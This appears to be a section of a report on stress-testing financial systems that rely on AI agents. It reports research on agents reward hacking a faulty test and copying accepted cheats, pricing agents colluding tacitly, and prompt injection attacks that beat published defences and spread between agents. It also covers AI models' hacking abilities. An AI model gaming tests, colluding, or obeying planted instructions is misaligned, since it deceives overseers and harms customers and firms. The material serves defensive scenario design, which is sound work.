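Economists usually use "herding" only for traders who copy each other, but from outside, copying looks much like traders reacting independently to the same information. Suppose a hundred funds' agents read a company's accounts and all mistake a one-off charge for a lasting loss. They sell within the same minute, without having seen each other's orders. The price drops. Other agents, including those that read the accounts correctly, see the fall, and some of them sell too. The independent reactions have now led to herding in the strict sense.

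In June 2026, Breeden warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). How likely agents are to respond in the same way depends partly on how similar their models are, which a map of suppliers cannot show.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, the average pair picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked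 wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

Chance is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people. It found that models' responses on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

Buying from different companies helped only modestly. With other factors held constant, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face than two models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones, even if different companies had built them. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points.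 A bank that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less variety than it expects, even if the new model comes from a different company.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A designer can use the same method to check a dependency map, by giving two supposedly separate models a few thousand hard questions and comparing their mistakes.

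Matching mistakes are only part of what a scenario needs. The chance that agents A and B make the same error on a given case is

P(same error) = P(A errs) × P(B errs, given that A errs) × P(they match, given that both err)

The share of cases on which agents A and B make the same error is the product of three rates: how often A errs, how often B errs when A does, and how often their errors match when both err. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the third rate. Suppose that each agent errs on 10% of cases. If the errors are independent and each agent picks one of three wrong actions at random, both make the same error on 0.33% of cases. If B instead errs on half of the cases where A does, and their errors match 60% of the time, the figure is 3%, which is nine times as high. The 50% is made up for this example, but a tester can measure the real rate by giving both agents the same cases. The effect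 also depends on whether the errors lead to the same action. If both agents misjudge a company but one buys and the other sells, the market barely moves.

The study also simulated the effect on a whole hiring market, in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank job applicants and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would have rejected, so the gap overstates the harm. Still, an applicant whom one model misjudges is more likely to be misjudged by the others.

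Shared errors also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the marking model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Firms that rely on a second model to check their agents should expect it to miss some of the errors the models share, which are the ones that matter most here.

The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on school and university exam questions rather than decisions about money. Models have since become much more accurate. If the link between accuracy and shared errors has held, a larger proportion of their mistakes are now the same across models.

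### The flash crash of May 2010

Agents that differ from one another can still do damage together. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by around 9% from the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a reconstruction of the event that September.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and, because they had limits on how much they could hold, sold them to each other within seconds. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

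This passing back and forth counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program offered 900 in the next. If the fast traders then doubled the volume by trading among themselves, the program offered 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived. It finished selling in about 20 minutes. Once in the previous twelve months, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

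At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the futures price began to rise. In individual shares, many automated traders had already withdrawn because prices were moving too fast for their limits. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from where they had been a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

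People still dispute who was most to blame. The futures exchange argued that the investment firm's order was too small a part of the trading to explain the fall, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders that year, including on that day. But the chain of reactions could have happened without anyone intending harm. Each program did roughly what its owner had asked, and the owners had chosen limits that made sense for one firm.

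AI agents differ from the trading programs of 2010 in ways that could make a similar failure either milder or worse. Those programs followed fixed rules that investigators could read afterwards. An agent built on a language model may respond to the same fall in prices differently on two days, which makes it harder to predict but also less likely to keep following a bad rule throughout. It also takes seconds or minutes to respond, where those programs took thousandths of a second. But the damage in 2010 took place in markets whose operators could pause trading and cancel trades. Nobody can pause every agent that orders medicines for hospitals, and cancelling an order does not undo a shortage that has already happened. A designer should ask who, if anyone, could impose the equivalent of that five-second stop in the chosen system, because in many systems no one could.

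### Whether agents are more alike than people

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) argued that a market full of AI traders would probably become more uniform over time. Hall imagined "Val", a neural network trained on past prices and all readable financial data. If Val made more money than human traders, investors would move their money to Val and the humans would leave. Hall had seen this happen on a smaller scale. Traders used to race each other to respond to new economic figures, but they can no longer realistically expect to beat a computer.

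On this view, today's markets have variety partly because no trader can read everything, so traders notice different things and disagree. Once firms settle on the best way to build Val, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a worse one. Hall also worried that a tiny change in prices might flip Val from buying to selling heavily, much as changing a few pixels can make an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon.

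The speech presented this as an intuition and also gave the case against it, which is that networks that take in different data, have different settings and aim for profits over different periods might form a system as varied as the human one. Hall thought it quite possible that AI would increase diversity at first and reduce it later. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported that in October 2025 Hall still described herding only as a potential risk.

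People don't always act independently either. Hall's own example of excessive agreement is from the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to copy the strategies of the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998. Some experimental evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, gave language models a trading game that researchers had used with people. Each player has a private clue about an asset's value and can see how earlier players traded. The models relied mostly on their own clue and followed the crowd less than human players had. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to herd where herding was profitable.

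That last result matters more for a scenario than the average does, because firms do tell trading agents to make money. It also suggests that the counter-view is strongest where firms' agents have different instructions, data and limits, since a shared model will then cause less trouble than the map implies. But several different models may still act alike if the firms all copied their limits from the same regulatory guidance. Hall made a similar point about stop-loss rules, which force a trader to sell once losses reach a set amount. The map therefore needs a column for each agent's limits, and the organisers should try several values for the share of agents that react alike, because nobody can yet justify a single value.

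### A habit that spreads

The agents in the Federal Reserve game saw only each other's trades. Agents that work in teams often see more, including finished work and how it was judged. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Its 17 experiments, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance, used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. That total counts each model session that submits work as one agent per round.

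Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to use special tricks to pass tests, and had to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An honest agent either submitted a correct program that failed or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

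Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of four and sixteen, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents whose instructions left it out.

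Then the agents began to see each other's work in a shared file that labelled each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In most of the later experiments, Vaid planted the cheating program in the file and changed one detail at a time, which makes it possible to distinguish cause from coincidence.

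Some agents still copied a cheat after it had been caught. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file copied it. One plausible reason is that they could still see code that passed in the file.

Warnings were more effective, provided they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and the cheat was against the rules, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. A similar note in the shared file, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

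The largest experiment placed 256 agents in each of twelve networks. Each agent could see unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. On the first of two programming problems, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

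Most of the 11% of agents that cheated in the first round cannot have seen the planted cheater's work, because only six of the 191 live agents, or about 3%, were its neighbours. A separate experiment may explain why the others cheated. In it, 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated, while none of those that saw an empty file did. A bad habit can therefore begin in several places at once because honest work keeps failing.

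None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the 44% figure, which describes agents on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, depends heavily on the task. Results also varied widely by model. A single accepted cheat in the file raised cheating to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, 86% for gpt-4.1 and 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These 2026 results count against any scenario in which every agent falls for the same thing. The ranking of models may not be stable, however. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

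For agents at work in banks or hospitals, the study shows that testing an agent alone can badly understate how much it will misbehave in a team. The study does not estimate how often contagion happens in practice. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most importantly, the agents could read each other's work, which payment agents at different banks usually cannot do. Misbehaviour is more likely to spread between organisations through a supplier's shared memory of past cases, or through a code library to which many firms' agents contribute. The code library seems the better place to begin, since coding agents are among the most common kinds in British finance.

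Habits also carried over less from one agent to another than within a single agent. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A designer can use this to decide how long contagion lasts in a scenario. It may fade within hours if firms can restart their agents and delete the shared examples, but it might last longer if the examples have entered the data that a supplier uses to train its next model.

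### Agents that keep prices high

Sellers can collude without communicating. If they compete in the same market day after day, each may learn that a price cut brings retaliation and so keep its prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Experiments usually compare agents' prices with two benchmarks. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences (2025)*, for example, uses the price two rivals would set if they competed only once and the price a monopolist who owned both would set. Prices that stay well above the lower benchmark suggest collusion.

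In the best-known study, by Fish and colleagues, language-model agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. To find out why, the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). The agent then set significantly higher prices, which suggests that fear of retaliation, or at least text about it, helped keep prices high. Small changes to the instructions also had large effects on prices.

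How well this works depends on the number of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave weight to future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five only 3%. A textbook model explains most of the pattern. Suppose that n identical sellers share a monopoly profit of M in each period. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of M once, and then earns nothing because they retaliate for good. If a pound in the next period is worth δ pounds now, keeping the price high pays when

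M / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 and five need at least 0.8, so a larger group needs more patience. The model does not explain why three agents charged more than two, though the three did take longer to settle.

Differences between the sellers weakened collusion. Prices fell when one agent was less patient than the other. Collusion broke down completely when a language-model agent competed with a simpler program that learns by trial and error, because the simpler program could not interpret the agent's price signals. These results are better evidence for the benefits of diversity than any from the research on herding, although they come from simulated markets with a handful of sellers. Outside finance, they suggest that a health service should worry most about medicines with two or three suppliers whose pricing agents run on similar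 models.

High prices harm customers, but they build up slowly and are hardly a shock. They matter in a stress test when agents that have avoided competing must suddenly supply something that everyone needs. In the 2024 speech, Hall described research by Dou and colleagues in which simulated AI traders earned almost as much as a full cartel. The traders learned to punish any rival that stopped cooperating when prices carried little noise, and they all learned to trade too cautiously when there was a lot of it. In both cases prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, so it was harder to buy or sell without moving the price. Such a market has less liquidity to draw on when a real shock arrives.

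Hall's second imaginary trader, "Flo", studies what other traders are about to do. Flo might learn that turbulent markets are the most profitable and so act to make a shock worse. This incentive could stay hidden when markets are calm. The FPC raised the same concern in April 2025, writing that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit", according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. Human traders can have the same incentive, and the FCA's market abuse rules exist partly to restrain them. Hall suggested training agents to respect those rules and testing whether they valued compliance or only avoided getting caught.

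Hall returned to trading agents on 11 November 2026 in a speech to a quantitative finance workshop, listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as *Principals and Agents*. The warnings Jakubowski reported from the speech show that the main worries of 2024 remained after two and a half years of progress in AI. In 2024, Hall had stressed that these were possible future risks that nobody was yet seeing in the market.

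The earlier speech also recommended that authorities look for scenarios that bring out an agent's worst behaviour, use them to learn how it reacts and not just whether the firm survives, and repeat the tests because the reactions can change. To look for a Flo, a tester could put the same agent through the same simulated crisis twice, once with assets that gain when prices fall and once without them. If the agent sells much more aggressively when it holds those assets, the tester should find out why.

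### A specimen scenario

In the invented scenario below, agents manage companies' spare cash. It starts with a parallel reaction and adds contagion and collusion as separate variants, so that the organisers can see the effect of each. Participants receive the first five rows, and the organisers withhold the rest until the participants have written down what they would do.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
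| Service to protect | Companies must be able to pay wages and suppliers. |
| Limits | Payments due today arrive today. Agents make no more than 1,000 wrong transfers, the most that staff can reverse in a day. |
| Background | It is the last working day of the quarter. 1,200 companies keep an average of £5 million each at Bank N, and agents manage the money. Each agent may move £1 million every ten minutes without approval. Bank N can pay out £2.4 billion before it has to borrow. |
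| Opening event | At 10:05 Bank N publishes a correction to an old set of accounts. It is accurate and harmless. Agents on Model 1, which serves 720 of the companies, read it as a sign that the bank is short of cash. At 10:10 each of them moves £1 million to another bank. No system reports an error. |
| Questions | Companies: who would notice, and how fast could they stop the agent? Bank N: what would you do at 10:15, and whom would you call? Other banks: would you accept the deposits, and would you lend to Bank N? Agent suppliers: could you stop the transfers for all your customers at once? |
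| If nobody acts | The transfers pass 1,000 at 10:20. Bank N runs out of ready cash at 10:40. By 10:50 it has lost £3.6 billion. |
| Other severities | If only 360 agents misread the notice, Bank N loses £1.8 billion and need not borrow. If 1,080 do, it runs out at 10:30. |
| Contagion variant | Agents on Model 2, which serves the other 480 companies, read the notice correctly. But they can see a shared log that labels the first transfers "approved". From 10:20 one in three copies them, and Bank N runs out at 10:30 instead of 10:40. |
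| Collusion variant | Agents set the overnight lending rates at the three banks that usually lend to Bank N. Since spring they have kept those rates a third above the competitive level. Today none of them offers Bank N a better rate than the others. |
| What to record | When the first person noticed, when the last wrong transfer left, how many transfers staff had to reverse, and which payments missed the deadline. |
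| What to replace | Wherever firms can run their real agents on the notice in a safe copy of their systems, the organisers use the results in place of the invented shares. |

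## When an attacker manipulates agents at scale

In the Bank N scenario, a harmless notice happened to confuse the agents of 720 companies. An attacker could forge a more alarming notice, release it when the bank was shortest of cash, and send another as soon as the bank denied the first. The Bank of England could set the paths of about 200 variables in advance for its private markets scenario because a recession does not change course when banks prepare for it. An attacker chooses the time and target and adapts to the response, so the attacker's moves cannot all be set in advance.

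Designers should judge the plausibility of an attack differently from that of a random failure. A random failure during working hours has about a 1 in 21 chance of falling on the last working day of the month, and a 1 in 84 chance of falling in the last two hours of that day. An attacker can choose those two hours. Counting the unusual conditions that have to coincide is still useful, but designers should leave out the ones the attacker controls.

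A fixed script also rewards firms for preparing for that particular script. Suppose a group of payment firms can put its effort into a back-up model, staff who check payments, or a mix of the two. The losses below are invented.

| How the firms prepare | Loss if the agents stop | Loss if the agents pay the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up model only | £1 million | £9 million |
| Staff checks only | £6 million | £2 million |
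| Some of each | £4 million | £4 million |

If every test is an outage, the back-up model looks best. An attacker who learns of this choice will misdirect payments instead, and the firms will lose £9 million. Against someone who moves second, the firms should choose the preparation d that gives

minimum over d of [maximum over a of L(d, a)]

where a is the attack and L is the loss. Here the answer is to do some of each, although that is never the best preparation for either attack alone.

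### A scenario with decision points

The organisers can script only the opening of the attack and a series of decision points, at which participants commit to a response before learning what happens next. A small team, known as a red team, plays the attacker and chooses its next move after seeing part of that response. An attack on Bank N might run like this.

| Time | What participants learn | What they must decide | What the attacker might do next |
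|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Agents are moving money out of Bank N after reading a forged notice | Bank N: deny the notice now, or investigate first? | Forge a second notice that seems to confirm the first |
| 10:20 | Only agents on Model 1 believed the notice | Companies: stop those agents, or all agents? | If Model 2 is still running, aim the next false item at it |
| 10:40 | A supplier offers an urgent fix | Companies: install it now, or test it first? | Send a fake fix to those in a hurry, or repeat the attack on those that wait |
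| 14:00 | The wrong transfers have stopped | Companies: restart the agents in time to pay wages? | Stay quiet until they restart |

Each option costs the participants something, so none of them can get through the day by following a checklist.

The red team needs limits, or it will always win. The organisers should give it perhaps five moves and a specific aim, since a thief wants payments to go through and a saboteur wants them to stop. The team should see only what a real attacker could see, such as public statements and which services still respond. A referee decides whether each move works. The team can describe moves by their effect ("agents on Model 2 now see a false balance"), so nobody has to write a working attack.

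An adaptive exercise is hard to repeat, and its results depend on the red team's skill. Organisers can run the exercise twice from the same starting point, first with the attacker's moves fixed and then with the red team free to choose them. If the fixed attack causes 900 wrong transfers and the adaptive one causes 2,500, only the fixed attack stays within the limit of 1,000 for Bank N's customers.

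### Four routes to many agents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The planted text could be in an invoice, a web page or a shared customer record. How far it spreads depends on how many agents read that item, how many follow the instructions, and whether they pass them on. The damage depends on what the agents are permitted to do, since an agent that pays invoices can send money, while one that summarises them can mislead a clerk.

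An attacker can also corrupt data or tools that agents rely on, such as a list of payees or a program that looks up balances. The agents then follow their legitimate instructions and still do the wrong thing, much as the firms in the Bank's 2022 test would have paid the wrong accounts. How far the harm spreads depends on how many organisations use the source and whether they check it against another. False entries may also remain in agents' stored notes after someone has corrected the original.

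Compromised software updates can spread further. In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the intruders then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The other customers still had to check whether they had been broken into. The most important factors for this route are how many customers install updates automatically and whether the supplier releases them in stages, with enough time between stages for someone to notice a problem.

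The last route requires no access to any firm's systems. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes before recovering. How far false information aimed at agents spreads depends on how many of them read it, how similarly they judge it and how quickly a correction reaches them. Two models that make many of the same errors are a greater danger here than two that only use the same cloud provider.

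### How often agents obey planted instructions

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. When the testers wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

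Later models have resisted attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models as they used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on models from several companies, and resistance correlated only weakly with capability. The models of December 2026 are newer than any of those tested.

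It is easy to misread such averages. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a designer might expect a planted item that 1,200 agents read to hijack six of them. But an attacker can rehearse on a private account first. If each wording has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n wordings works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5% and 500 wordings, that comes to 92%. The wording that worked might then fool most agents on the same model. The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's chances because it treats attempts as independent. In the American test, 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost always have included a success, but the actual rate reached only 80% because some tasks stayed hard. Differences in firms' instructions and tools would also protect some agents. Still, a low success rate mostly shows how long an attacker would need to prepare, and the designer should set the share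 of agents affected separately.

Published figures for defences need similar care. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that its safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%, across 123 test cases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found failure rates near zero for most of them. Like a scenario with a fixed script, those original tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

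Limiting what a fooled agent can do seems to be a sturdier defense. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, then restricts where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It would not help if a trusted database contained a false balance.

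Planted instructions can also pass between agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov placed hostile content on web pages that teams of agents would visit. Teams using GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software that coordinated them. Some attacks succeeded even though the agents resisted injection when tested alone. One agent reported what it had read, and the others treated the report as coming from a teammate. Cheating spread in a similar way within Vaid's teams, with no attacker involved.

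These teams were all inside one system, so the result is only weak evidence of how easily an instruction would spread from one company's agents to another's. It would most likely spread through the invoices and emails that companies already exchange. A firm can make this much harder by letting its agents pass on only fixed fields, such as an amount and an account number, instead of free text. A scenario that includes spread between organisations should therefore specify what their agents can send each other.

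### What the strongest models can do as attackers

Attackers also use AI, which may reduce the skill they need. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a network connection but no login, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network only that April.

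GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The sample is small, and a model with a 78% success rate would also succeed in all 12 runs about once in 20 tries. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, an attack begun at 6 p.m. would finish before 9:30 the next morning, and attacking sixty similar networks would cost about $10,000.

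The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems investigated alarms or fought back. AISI had disabled one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

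Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found weaknesses that defenders could use. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual network attack tasks but 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Nobody was watching AISI's network, so these results still leave alert defenders a good chance of stopping an attack. A realistic scenario should therefore include at least one moment when staff could catch the intruder early.

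Limits on access to the most capable models are a weaker obstacle to attackers than they appear. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company further restricts high-risk accounts. But attackers can use other models. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished at first. A cheap piece of added software then closed the gap (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). If downloadable models keep trailing the best ones by four to eight months, some could match Astra between about April and August 2027. Designers of stress scenarios therefore need not assume that the attacker is a government.

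### Whether defenders gain as much

Developers also use the same models to find flaws in software so they can be fixed. The Bank of England reports that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used a model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but had disclosed only 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Maintainers have to check each report, write a fix and test it, and users then have to install it. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so a delay at any of these steps can leave users exposed.

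Suppose that a supplier has N flaws that attackers could find in a month, and fails to fix each one in time with probability m. The chance that at least one stays open is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

With 100 flaws and a 2% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure is 87%. If AI doubles the number of flaws that attackers can find, the supplier has to halve its failure rate to keep that chance at 87%. A twentyfold increase would require a failure rate of 0.1%. The calculation leaves out the defenders' best argument, that a properly fixed flaw is gone for good. After a few years of heavy fixing, attackers might have fewer flaws to find than they do now.

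Many organisations will find it difficult to get there. Breeden warned that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so a firm that installs fixes slowly may be worse off after publication. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). AI companies' safeguards sometimes hinder defenders too. Many found that models refused their requests, and OpenAI responded with a less restricted model for vetted users (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*).

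Until September, suppliers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, which gave grounds for optimism. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that attackers were often using cheap open models. Firms that do the basics well should therefore be better protected than those that don't.

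Large banks may well keep pace with attackers, but a system-wide scenario depends more on the weakest supplier that many of them share. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* identifies open-source projects, small businesses and the old control systems of water and electricity companies as most in need of help. Faster bug-fixing also won't do much about prompt injection, which comes from how language models process text and has no single fix to install.

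### What the Bank plans to test

The Bank of England set out three possible futures in its July report. In the best, defenders stay ahead but strain under constant updates. In the worst, known flaws pile up faster than anyone can fix them. In the middle, large firms defend themselves well, but attackers reach them through smaller suppliers, shared software or sectors such as telecoms. The middle case is probably the most useful for a stress scenario, because it is severe without requiring every defence to fail.

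The frontier AI scenario in the Bank's 2027 operational test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond and restore services, according to Business Quarter. Participants will probably take it seriously, since 88% of firms in the Bank and FCA survey expected a moderate or high effect on their risks. The authorities' December 2026 rehearsal for simultaneous incidents is relevant because an attacker could time a second incident for when the authorities are busy with the first.

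The Bank is also updating CBEST, its intelligence-led testing scheme, to reflect what attackers can now do. In a CBEST test, specialists study who might attack a particular firm and how, then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems. CBEST therefore already includes an adaptive opponent, which a written scenario lacks. But it tests one firm at a time, while the operational test covers many firms without a live attack. The Bank could combine the two by giving the red team in the sector-wide exercise the entry points that CBEST testers find most often.

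All of this could go ahead without involving any agent that a bank runs. An attacker who uses AI to break into ordinary software poses a different threat from one who feeds false instructions to the bank's own agents, and a "frontier AI" scenario could cover only the first. To cover the second, CBEST testers could plant harmless instructions in material that a firm's agents read, such as a request to add a code word to a report, and see how far the code word spreads. Recovery would need a separate test. After an outage, staff can restart the agents as soon as the service returns, but after an attack they first have to establish that the attacker has gone. Breeden has asked whether key firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal", or empty machines. For agents, that would include rebuilding their stored notes, where a planted instruction could survive a restart.

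## Calculating second-round effects

Once the opening event has stopped or misled many agents, the designer has to estimate how much more harm will follow as firms, people and agents react. Designers usually do this in rounds. They calculate the harm from the opening event, work out how each group would react, add the harm from those reactions, and repeat the last two steps until the extra harm is too small to matter.

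Harm spreads between organisations through five main channels. A firm that has to sell assets pushes down their price for everyone else who holds them. A firm that cannot pay its debts causes losses for its creditors. Rivals or staff have to take on the work that a failed provider would have done. Customers who lose confidence take their money elsewhere. Agents also act on what other agents have written or done, including their mistakes. Economists have standard models of unpaid debts and forced sales, and physicists have a standard model of overload. Lost confidence and copied mistakes have no equally standard model, but a simple calculation gives a first estimate for both.

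### Unpaid debts

When firms owe each other money, what one can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to settle all the debts at once. Each firm pays everything it owes or, if it cannot, everything it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims:

payment by a firm = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its own cash + what other firms pay it)

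Eisenberg and Noe proved that a set of payments satisfying this rule for every firm always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

Suppose payment firm A owes its customers £40 million and firm B £60 million. B owes its own customers £30 million and A £50 million. After a morning of wrong transfers, A has £30 million in cash and B has £25 million. B could pay its debts in full if A did. But A owes £100 million and could raise at most £80 million, even if B paid everything. Since 60% of A's payments go to B and 62.5% of B's go to A,

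A pays 30 + 0.625 × (what B pays)

B pays 25 + 0.6 × (what A pays)

In the solution, A pays £73 million and B pays £68.8 million. A regulator who looked only at A, and assumed that B would pay in full, would have expected A to pay £80 million and would have missed B's failure.

The two firms owe their customers £70 million, and the customers receive £55 million, which is all the cash the firms started with. In this model, contagion affects who bears the loss but doesn't increase the total. This may help explain why some studies have found that debts between banks matter little. Borio and colleagues cite a model of Austrian banks in which these debts had only a minor effect, and banks failed together mostly because they were exposed to the same risks.

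The calculation requires each firm's cash holdings and a table of who owes what to whom. Authorities rarely have a complete table, and errors in the table can make contagion look noticeably milder than it is. The basic model also leaves out bankruptcy costs, which can destroy a lot of value.

A bigger gap for agent failures is that the model assumes a firm with money can send it. A firm whose agents have stopped may have plenty of cash and still miss the deadline, leaving its creditors short that day. The designer can add a third limit to the rule, the amount the firm's staff can send before the deadline, so that each firm pays the smallest of the three amounts.

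### Forced sales

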